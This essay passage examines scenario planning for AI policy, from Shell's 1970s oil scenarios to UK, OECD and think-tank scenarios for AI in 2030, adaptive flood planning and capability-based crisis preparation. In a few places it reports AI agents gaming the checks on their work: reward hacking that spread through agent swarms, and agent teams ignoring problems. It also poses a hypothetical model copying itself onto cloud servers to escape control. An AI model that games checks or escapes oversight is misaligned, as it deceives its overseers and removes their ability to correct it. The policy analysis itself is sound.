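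Wack's team then studied what each oil-exporting country would want. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would run down. No major exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so the team expected exporters to hold back production and raise prices.

In September 1972 Shell's scenario team showed top managers two families of scenarios. One contained an oil supply disruption in 1975, when exporters and oil companies were due to renegotiate prices. In the other, supply stayed sufficient, and the team used it to show how much would have to go right. One version needed three "miracles", the first of which was finding enough new oil in every major producing region. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of that at 30% for each region. If there were three regions and their outcomes were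 independent, the chance of success in all of them would be less than 3%.

The disruption came in October 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenarios.

### How much Shell did with the warning

Before the embargo, Shell's management extended scenario planning to its main offices and larger operating companies. It asked those companies to test their strategies against the disruption and warned the governments of major oil-consuming countries about it. But Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentations. The team tried again in 1973, telling refinery managers that oil was about to become a low-growth industry. The embargo convinced those who still had doubts.

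A profile of Wack in strategy+business makes larger claims, crediting Shell's planners with alerting its directors to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse in oil prices and the fall of the Soviet Union. According to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, Shell reportedly rose from seventh to second place among the big oil companies, but scholars dispute whether scenarios were the reason. Wack's article is the most detailed account, but he was describing his own work 12 years later. He gave no figures for the investments Shell changed and did not compare Shell with its competitors.

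Shell's planners also said how likely they thought the disruption was, which many later users of scenarios avoid doing. They judged it the most likely outcome in 1972 and inevitable in 1973. Much of Shell's success came from a good analysis of supply and demand, so it is weak evidence for writing several stories without saying which is most likely.

### The procedure, step by step

In the most common version of scenario planning, planners build four scenarios from two uncertainties. Suppose an American state's labour department is considering a retraining programme for office workers who lose their jobs to AI.

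The department begins by listing everything that could affect the programme, then picks the two factors that are both important and uncertain. These are how capable AI becomes at office work and how quickly employers adopt it. Wack called important factors that are certain "predetermined". His example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which is sure to reach the cities downstream within days. The number of office workers who will reach retirement age by 2029 is nearly as certain, so it belongs in every scenario.

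The department then sets two extremes for each uncertainty. AI either stays at its late-2026 level or keeps improving at the recent pace. Employers either adopt it as gradually as they have so far, or most large ones reorganise their offices around it by 2029. This gives four combinations.

Next, the department discards any combination that contradicts itself. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives an example based on the 1973 crisis, in which a cartel cannot keep up an oil embargo once its members have stopped cooperating. Stalled AI is compatible with fast adoption, because employers can go on finding uses for existing models, so the department keeps all four combinations.

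Planners often turn each combination into a narrative by backcasting, which means assuming the imagined future has happened and working backwards to the events that would have produced it. For example, if half the state's call centres have closed by 2029 even though AI has hardly improved, software companies must have built dependable products around existing models, and early adopters must have profited enough for others to copy them. Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual standards for these narratives. Each should be plausible, consistent and relevant to the decision, and should challenge the organisation's expectations. The narratives should also differ in structure instead of being variations on one theme.

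Finally, the department stress-tests its policies by checking how each would perform in every scenario, including the unwelcome ones. *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop* (Franco, Meadows and Armstrong, 2013) compares scenarios used this way to wind tunnels.

| Policy | Stalled AI, slow adoption | Stalled AI, fast adoption | Fast progress, slow adoption | Fast progress, fast adoption |
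|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a large programme now | Mostly wasted | Useful | Mostly wasted | Useful, but some courses soon out of date |
| Start a pilot that can expand within a year | Small cost | Useful after a delay | Small cost | Useful after a delay |
| Wait until jobs disappear | No cost | Help comes late | No cost | Help comes too late for many |

The pilot does tolerably well in every scenario, so planners would call it robust. But the table doesn't show how likely each scenario is. If the department were almost sure of fast adoption, it would do better to build the large programme now.

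Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that organisations cannot hold a new workshop each time conditions change, which is a serious drawback when AI's time horizon doubles within months. Their program, Polyscene, generates every distinct outcome that a set number of events can produce. In one test, they gave it the relations among six countries at the start of 2021 and allowed five events. Its scenarios included wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries, among them all three pairs that had gone to war by 2026. They already knew about those wars when they published the test, so forecasting events that have not yet happened would be a stricter test.

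### What the experiments measured

By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenario planning. Research on its effects has developed much more slowly. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that most of the literature explains how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence for the features it recommends. A technical report for the European Environment Agency gathered 52 pieces of research that evaluate scenarios and still noted a shortage of such work. The field now has so many reviews that Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette published a review of reviews in 2023, but these cannot substitute for the experiments it lacks.

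Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments, all on students. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to estimate quantities such as a company's market share and to give a range around each estimate. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios, as people should if they have been overconfident, but the experiment had no control group. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek ran an experiment with a control group, in which psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population five decades ahead. Those who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts.

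In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. People who have just worked through an elaborate method may rate their decisions highly whether or not the method helped.

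Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts instead. They ran one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where company executives, government planners and others assessed highways, ports and other investments for the next 30 years. Each agency had said it would consider the results in its planning. The experts gave recommendations before seeing any scenario and again after discussing several.

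After experts used scenarios, 55% of their judgements changed at a state transport department and 69% at an ocean port. Average confidence at the port barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%, so the experts there became neither more nor less cautious overall. There was no control group, so some of the changes may have come from people answering the same question differently a few days later.

The clearest benefit appeared at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. After they discussed several scenarios, the share of the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share of the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. That is encouraging for institutions planning for AI, which may have to change course often. But the experts read in the questionnaire how flexible each option was,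 which may have prompted some of the shift, and Phadnis and colleagues did not test whether the flexible choices were better.

A later experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, recorded what people did in a business simulation game where they had to change strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined several futures were more likely to switch. Because the game rewarded switching, the experiment cannot show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon a strategy they should keep.

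| Experiment | Participants | What it measured | Effect of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Ranges around forecasts | Wider ranges |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates | Confidence in forecasts | More confidence |
| Meissner and Wulf | Graduate management students | Framing bias and self-rated decision quality | Less bias, higher ratings |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Recommendations on real investments | No overall change in confidence, more flexible choices |
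| *Overcoming strategic persistence* | Players of a business game | Choices in the game | More switching to a new strategy |

None of these five experiments tracked an organisation's later decisions. The business game came closest to measuring behaviour and the transport workshops to a real setting, although the workshop experts were not accountable for their advice. Phadnis and colleagues mention a separate study linking scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits in companies, but stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

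### When a good story feels like a forecast

Many forecasters object that scenarios mislead people because they are stories. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true, since every detail has to be right. If a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a 33% chance of happening. A version with only the first three steps has a 51% chance, but readers may find it less believable because it explains less. In Scoblic and Tetlock's example, people might think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, though it cannot be.

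Defenders of scenarios reply that critics misunderstand what scenarios are for. Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future", according to the Harvard Business Review (2013). An unlikely scenario can still expose a weakness in a plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and recommends planning for advanced AI the same way.

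The reply is sound if readers use scenarios only to test plans, but the transport workshops suggest that many don't. Phadnis and colleagues assigned each expert one scenario at random within each type of organisation. The experts spent the morning on that scenario, before seeing the full set, and then said again whether the agency should make each investment. At the port, they changed 132 judgements about investments that their group had found clearly useful or clearly wasteful in its scenario. Of these changes, 87 (66%) were in the direction the scenario favoured, compared with about half if the scenario had made no difference. So the scenario that experts happened to be assigned affected their advice about the real world.

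The experts' own votes helped decide which investments counted as useful, so the true effect may be smaller. But Kuhn and Sniezek's students also became more confident in their forecasts after reading scenarios, and readers of "AI 2027" checked its benchmark figures month by month, as they would predictions.

Scenarios also had the least effect on the judgements people were most certain about. At the state transport department, experts changed 36% of these judgements, compared with about 70% of the others. Part of this gap is an artefact of the scale, because someone already at the top cannot become more certain. Even so, an official who is sure that AI will or won't stall may leave a workshop with the same view.

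An institution can reduce the risk by showing everyone all the scenarios before asking for recommendations. It can also ask people to estimate the probability of the general outcome, such as heavy job losses from any cause, before anyone reads a detailed account of how it might happen.

### Attaching forecasting questions to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock think scenarios and forecasts have opposite weaknesses. A set of scenarios can cover so many futures that it gives no guidance. RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, for example, ranged from "triumphant" to "imploding". Forecasters can put a probability on a precise question, but the answer may be too narrow to guide policy. Their accuracy also falls towards random guessing when they look three to five years ahead.

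One proposal is to write a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario, so that the answers indicate which future is approaching. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. Fixing the questions in advance also makes it harder for analysts to read every news story as confirmation of the scenario they favour.

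Choosing informative questions is difficult. One proposed sign that China would be triumphant in 2050 was economic growth above 10% in 2023. Growth that year was about 5%, but this is weak evidence about 2050, because growth above 10% was unlikely in any scenario. If its chance was 10% in the triumphant scenario and 1% in the others, someone who initially gave the triumphant scenario a 25% chance should have lowered that only to 23%.

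The labour department could ask three questions about 2027:

- Will METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 80 hours for a public model by the end of the year?
- Will Gallup find that at least 25% of US employees used AI daily in the third quarter, up from 16% a year earlier?
- Will official payroll figures for September show at least 5% fewer office jobs in the state than a year before?

Eighty hours is two working weeks. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar signal, AI completing multi-week software projects by itself, as a reason to reconsider plans that assume slow progress. METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. It would reach 80 hours in May 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in October 2027 if it doubled every seven months.

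Before any answers arrive, the department writes down how likely a "yes" would be in each scenario. The figures here are invented, and the last column assumes the department first gave each scenario a 25% chance.

| Scenario | 80-hour time horizon | 25% daily use | 5% fewer office jobs | Chance of the scenario if the answers are yes, no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled AI, slow adoption | 5% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
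| Stalled AI, fast adoption | 5% | 80% | 20% | 1% |
| Fast progress, slow adoption | 90% | 15% | 5% | 82% |
| Fast progress, fast adoption | 90% | 80% | 40% | 12% |

The department calculates the last column by multiplying the chances of the three answers within each scenario. For fast progress with slow adoption, that is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or 0.727. The four products add up to 0.883, and 0.727 is 82% of that. The result is a rough guide because the calculation assumes that the answers are independent within each scenario and that one of the four scenarios will occur. METR could also change its tasks, which might alter the first answer even if AI had not changed.

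The department can learn something before the year ends because forecasters can estimate the answers. If in March they gave the first question a 73% chance of a "yes", that would imply an 80% chance of fast progress (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%). Scoblic and Tetlock consider this the main advantage over the warning signs intelligence agencies already watch for, because those have to appear before anyone can respond.

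Several organisations have tried versions of the idea. CSET's *Future Indices* describes a simplified one, in which the forecasting platform Foretell combined predictions about measurable quantities to track broad scenarios. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, sets out a five-step method since published by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Planners break scenarios down into drivers and signals, turn the signals into forecasting questions, use the forecasts to update the scenarios and brief policymakers in time for their planning cycle. The experiments on students and transport experts tested scenarios alone, so they provide no evidence that adding forecasting questions improves decisions.

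The RAND and Metaculus method also ranks questions by how much their answers could affect the decision. For the labour department, the question about METR's time horizon would probably attract the most attention but matter least. In the stress test, the large programme is useful when employers adopt AI quickly and mostly wasted when they don't, whether or not AI keeps improving. The Gallup question therefore matters most. With the invented figures, a "yes" would raise the chance of fast adoption from 50% to 84%, and a "no" would lower it to 19%. If the department started its pilot now and got a "yes" at the end of 2027, it could have the full programme running by the end of 2028.

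## How government scenarios for AI in 2030 have aged

The British government has published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, the first written in 2023 and the second in 2026. Comparing them shows how far its idea of slow progress moved in under three years. The slow end of the 2026 set can already be checked against what AI could do by December of that year.

### The 2023 set

The Government Office for Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023, with help from over 70 experts in industry, universities and government. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains that the office listed 27 factors that were important to AI's future and hard to predict, then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

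It described two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 possible combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made little sense, leaving 13. Experts voted on these to choose the final five.

The office left new British policies out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought reaching one would require government action.

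In the slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 still struggles with complex multi-step reasoning and usually needs close supervision. Semi-autonomous agents exist, but only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use them. An "AI bust" in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis, and investors turn to fusion energy and quantum computing.

The scenarios use evidence from around October 2023, but the office did not publish them until April 2025. A capability that doubles every seven months would have grown sixfold in that time. The office had warned that parts of the set might soon become dated, and "AI Disappoints" did, as no bust came in 2025. Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled that year, according to the office's next edition, which also describes AI systems that reason through problems in several steps and carry out long tasks with little help.

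### From "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn"

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the set with five new scenarios. It kept the method but made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how many jobs it replaces. It also sorted the new scenarios into three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The scores below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the 2023 scores come from the office's web version of the earlier set.

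| 2026 scenario | AI in 2030 | Capability score | Adoption score | Closest 2023 scenario | Its capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | 1 | 1 | AI Disappoints | 1 |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | 1 | 3 | AI "Wild West" | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | 3 | 4 | None | – |
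| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | 3 | 5 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | 5 | 4 | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 |

The office renamed its "AI Disappoints" scenario because it now thought AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It reasoned that companies would keep finding ways to build products from models even if the models no longer improved quickly. It also moved the scenario's market crash from 2025 to 2028.

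Scores from the two editions cannot be compared directly because the scale changed. "Open Frontier" scores 1 for capability and its predecessor scored 3, but the lower score does not mean the office had become more pessimistic. In the 2026 set, even a capability score of 1 means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of June 2026.

### "Slow Burn" after six months

The office described the slowest trajectory in enough detail to check it. By early December 2026, AI had already reached or passed several of the features that the office gave it for 2030:

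| Slowest trajectory for 2030 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms experts in software, cybersecurity and optimisation | Largely reached |
| It completes tasks in these fields that take an expert days | Reached at a 50% success rate |
| It writes nearly all code | Most code at leading AI companies |
| It speeds up AI research without fully automating it | Reached at Anthropic |
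| It contributes to drug discovery | Early laboratory results |
| It remains limited at producing novel insights | No longer true in mathematics |
| AI agents plan, delegate and check one another's work | Checking is unreliable |
| Skilled people remain better at open-ended work | Still true |
| It has a basic ability to learn on the job | Not clearly reached |
| Robots do precise, repetitive tasks in places such as factories | Reached in a demonstration |

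The evidence is strongest for verifiable tasks. METR's November results support this for coding and optimisation, and a time horizon of 27 hours is more than three working days. In cybersecurity, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, says that each company had found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

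Mathematics is the clearest case of AI passing a limit in the office's 2030 scenarios. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

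AI models also solved famous open problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

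The office's middle trajectory is the only one that mentions mathematics as a field where AI far outperforms experts. By that description, AI's mathematical ability in late 2026 already belonged in a faster future than "Slow Burn". The office may have had other kinds of insight in mind, since computers can check proofs and it warned that creating hypotheses and designing experiments are much harder for AI than verifiable work. Even so, its own scenarios place this level of mathematical ability in the middle trajectory.

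Results in other sciences were more modest. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that proteins based on its model's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, an early step towards a drug. Specialised biology models helped, and about 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News.

AI also remained weak at several things the office expected to stay difficult, including open-ended research and designing evaluations, as Kapoor et al. and METR found. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) found that agents working in teams checked less and ignored problems more often than a single agent did, but that naming one agent as safety lead helped.

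Learning on the job is harder to judge. The office noted in June that many models can retrieve information from past conversations but have no natural way to keep learning from experience, and that retraining can make them lose earlier skills. The mathematical results do not change this assessment, because a model can prove a theorem without retaining it.

In the office's slowest trajectory, robots do only repetitive work in controlled settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That matches the slowest trajectory but not the middle one, in which robots also deal with people and changing conditions. Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, also from November, reports that the best general-purpose model succeeded in 61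 of 100 simulated attempts.

### Why the low end was so close to the present

The slowest trajectory was too close to the present for verifiable work, and the office could have seen this in June from its own figures. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows only after 2028. The office put the time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. If that doubled every seven months until the start of 2028, it would reach about 117 hours, nearly three working weeks. Yet in the slowest trajectory, the tasks AI can complete in 2030 are ones that take an expert only "days".

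The office may have meant tasks that AI completes dependably, a higher standard than success half the time. The newest models' 80% time horizon was probably about five hours in November. It would have to grow nearly fivefold to reach three working days (24 hours), which would take until about July 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or March 2028 if it doubled every seven months. Even by this stricter standard, AI would reach the low end around two years early unless progress slowed soon.

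This may be partly because the office used two different growth rates. Its review of the evidence gives a doubling time of about seven months, but the growth from 2024 to 2026 reported in its introduction implies about three months. Scenario writers could catch such problems by extending the current trend to one year after publication. If their slowest scenario falls below that point, they should raise it or say that it describes a stall.

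### Scenarios as tests, not predictions

The office responds to such criticism by saying that its scenarios "are not predictions" and that the real future may combine parts of several. It also says it focused on broad outcomes, such as where people will still have an advantage over AI, rather than tracking individual models, which would soon be out of date.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that "Slow Burn" will not come true, but a weaker one to a complaint about the scenarios' range. Officials use the slowest scenario to test whether a policy would still make sense if AI improved little. If AI in software and mathematics has already reached the level in that scenario, the scenario tests whether the policy suits the present. That is useful, but a department might wrongly believe it had also allowed for four more years of modest progress.

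A bigger gap is that none of the five scenarios combines highly capable AI with slow adoption, the future that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most likely. The two scenarios with a capability score of 1 score 1 or 3 on adoption, and the other three score 4 or 5. The office acknowledges that such a future is possible, and says its scenarios generally assume that people use AI more as it improves.

That missing future looks a lot like late 2026. AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while only about one in four British firms used AI, according to the office, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. A department that tests its plans against all five scenarios could still overlook the risk of paying for excellent systems that few of its staff use. It could write the missing scenario by combining the capabilities in "Transformation Economy"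 with the adoption in "Slow Burn".

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues made their scenarios for the OECD easier to check by attaching numbers to them. For each, they calculated how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by mid-2030:

| Scenario | Assumption about growth | Task length by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at double the 2025 level | 4 hours |
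| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

These appear to be 24-hour days, because the paper doubles a measured 741 minutes for science questions and calls the result one day. Twenty-four days would then be about 580 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. A reader who assumed eight-hour days would underestimate the total by two thirds.

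The calculation starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes in 2025. Counting from October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, the "progress continues" scenario implies a time horizon of about 8 hours by November 2026, and "progress accelerates" implies no more than about 10. METR's figure, from a changed set of tasks, was up to 27 hours. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 was 55% higher, and starting from it raises the two projections to about 13 and 16 hours. Software capabilities therefore still ran ahead of all four scenarios in the scenarios' first year.

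If time horizons hardly grew from now on, the "progress slows" scenario would turn out about right for 2030, since 48 hours is less than double the November figure.

The OECD paper deals better with uneven progress. It scores AI separately on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and handling objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. It also describes eight variants in which some abilities advance faster than others. In "Forgetful AI", systems do well at long and creative tasks but fail when they have to learn something lasting. In "Digital-Only AI", they remain poor at physical work. AI in late 2026 partly resembled both, so these variants may stay useful for longer than the four main scenarios.

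### The Centre for Future Generations' five

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers the widest range, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. It arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems, and describes their positions as approximate.

In its slowest scenario, "The Plateau", models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, a shortage of data limits progress, and AI agents learn to trick the software that checks their work instead of learning to do the tasks. The shortage of data did not stop progress in 2026, but the other two claims came partly true.

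In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most errors came from misreading images rather than faulty reasoning.

Cheating was common too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A government that had treated cheating or basic mistakes as signs of a plateau would have been wrong, because both occurred while AI was improving quickly. Before using a detail from one scenario as a warning sign, planners should ask whether it would also appear in the other scenarios.

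### What the scenarios leave out about likelihood

Neither the British nor the OECD scenarios come with probabilities. A meeting summary shows that an OECD expert group at first planned to assess the scenarios' relative likelihood (OECD, 2025), but the paper treats AI's future as too uncertain for that.

The experts consulted for the paper expected levels of performance that matched "progress slows" and "progress continues", although they had little confidence in their forecasts and considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Their forecasts would help a ministry decide where to spend most of its effort, but they appear late in the paper and not in the executive summary. There is also reason to treat them with caution, because software capabilities grew faster in the first year than in either scenario.

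The Centre for Future Generations said it chose its five scenarios to be plausible, thought-provoking and varied. Choosing them this way helps to find weaknesses in a plan, but it means planners can't assume that each scenario has a one-in-five chance.

### How governments have used them

The most detailed account of a department using the British scenarios is a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care, which the Government Office for Science published with the 2026 set. The department took high AI capability as its baseline instead of treating it as uncertain. It reasoned that the strategic question was how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI, and who would benefit, rather than whether such AI would exist.

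The department therefore used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It extended each scenario further into the future and examined how each would affect patients, staff, social care and equality. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, researchers and AI companies to find out whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing from them.

Assuming high capability looks sensible after the second half of 2026, at least for work that can be checked. But the department's choice also removed the two scenarios with the lowest adoption. In "Slow Burn", public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare, and legal liability and unreliable systems limit how much organisations let AI do. Hospitals could face all these problems even with very capable AI. The department still treated depth of adoption as uncertain, so it may have considered slow uptake within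 the scenarios it chose. Restoring a version of "Slow Burn" with better AI would have tested slow uptake more directly.

The case study describes how the department adapted the scenarios but mentions no budget, rule or purchase that the department changed as a result. The office says that departments across government have used its scenarios to test policies and regularly ask for them, and 13 government bodies contributed to the workshops for the new set. According to the OECD, its paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which advises policymakers. These accounts come from the organisations that produced the scenarios, and they show that officials and other advisers used the scenarios, but they don't show that any policy changed.

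Departments could provide better evidence with little extra work. Before a scenario exercise, officials would write down the policy they intended to adopt. Afterwards they would record what they changed and which scenario prompted it, and a year later they would check whether the change had helped. If the health department had dropped a contract because of the "Take-Off" scenario, for example, its auditors could compare the cost of the alternative with what the contract would have delivered.

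## Rules and plans that adjust as AI advances

An institution that has tested its policy against several scenarios may not know which one is happening until the policy has been running for years. Flood engineers and defence planners, who faced this problem long before AI regulators did, often commit only to the first steps and agree in advance what would trigger the next ones. AI laws and company policies now use similar designs.

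### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has protected London from storm surges since the early 1980s. Its builders expected it to last until 2030. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, wrote a plan that would work for a wide range of rates. The version ministers approved in 2012 assumes a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

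Planners call this approach adaptive pathways. A pathway is a sequence of measures, such as raising the river walls and then building a new barrier. The Environment Agency's flood plan, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), contains several pathways and a procedure for switching between them. The agency monitors ten indicators, including the condition of the defences and the number of people living behind them. It reviews these every five years and updates the plan every ten.

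Maintenance limits how long the present barrier can cope. Operators can close the gates about 50 times a year on average and still have time to look after them, and higher seas mean more closures. Raising the walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open for higher tides, which would delay the need for a new barrier. The agency can estimate when even that will stop being enough, and then work backwards:

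latest decision date = date the new defence is needed − lead time

The first full review changed several of these dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* says a replacement or upgraded barrier must be working by 2070. The agency had planned to choose one by 2050, which would have left 20 years to plan, approve and build it. It moved the decision to 2040 to allow more time for planning and approval. It also moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and allowed 10 to 15 years instead of five for planning the upgrades downstream.

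Some revisions went the other way. The agency cut its estimate of how much tidal habitat the estuary would lose from 1,200 hectares to 598. It had also favoured two options for the barrier, but the review found that the alternatives were now much closer to them in costs and benefits. The agency therefore kept every option open, including a barrier further downstream and land set aside to store floodwater.

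In August 2026 the dates came under pressure again. Officials had told ministers that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Greenwich Wire (2026). The IET, an engineering institution, gives the reported cost as at least £20 billion. The table shows what an earlier date would do to the decision:

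| New barrier needed by | Latest decision with a 20-year lead time | Latest decision with a 30-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |

If the agency needs 30 years and the barrier has to be ready by 2050, the decision is already six years late. An adaptive plan can therefore fail if the expected date of the threshold becomes earlier by more than the time left before the decision.

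This is a bigger danger with AI, because it changes much more between reviews. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100,000-fold. At the recent pace, AI's time horizon doubles every three or four months, so an agency that wanted no more than one doubling between reviews would need to hold them that often. It could keep the reviews short by checking a few indicators and reopening the whole plan only if one had crossed an agreed threshold.

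### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a related method, robust decision making, in 2003. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. They then revise the plan to address those failures and test it again. Suppose a government proposes to hire 50 AI evaluators and finds that the plan fails mainly when companies refuse to share unreleased models. It could then secure a legal right of access before deciding whether 50 is the right number. The method requires a model of how each measure affects the outcome, and nobody has a well-tested one for AI policy, though engineers have good ones for floods.

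### Preparing capabilities for AI crises

Planning for the most likely threat can leave a country unprepared for a similar one. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that governments should work out what they need to be able to do without assuming which crisis will come.

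A government can plan for an event without knowing how likely it is. For example, it can work out today who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone would have the legal power to shut the computers down.

Defence planners have used capability-based planning for decades. To apply it to AI, Mengesha and colleagues first collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three features, such as whether someone intended the harm, so that the scenarios wouldn't be nearly identical. An earlier American exercise had that problem, since 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

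The next step was a list of 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment". For every scenario, raters judge whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score how much it would help and how much it would harm others. A government can then rank the capabilities by a rule it chooses, such as "useful in the most scenarios" or "essential in the worst ones".

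The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two raters judged each one. Twelve of the 13 usually needed preparation. Two capabilities, getting government institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under every rule except one that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, getting institutions to work together qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail.

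Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative, with good reason. The research team did the rating itself, and no government has ever used some of the capabilities. When several scenarios fitted the same slot, the team chose the more severe, which makes improvisation look harder. But if the rankings hold up in a larger test, ministers who disagree about the risks could still use them to agree on what to prepare first.

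The cheapest preparation is to decide who is in charge. Companies have had to report serious AI incidents under the EU's AI Act since August 2026 and under a California law since January, but a report helps only if someone who receives it can act on it. The method does not specify when a government should start building its more expensive capabilities, so the government also needs triggers for that decision.

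### Thresholds based on computing power

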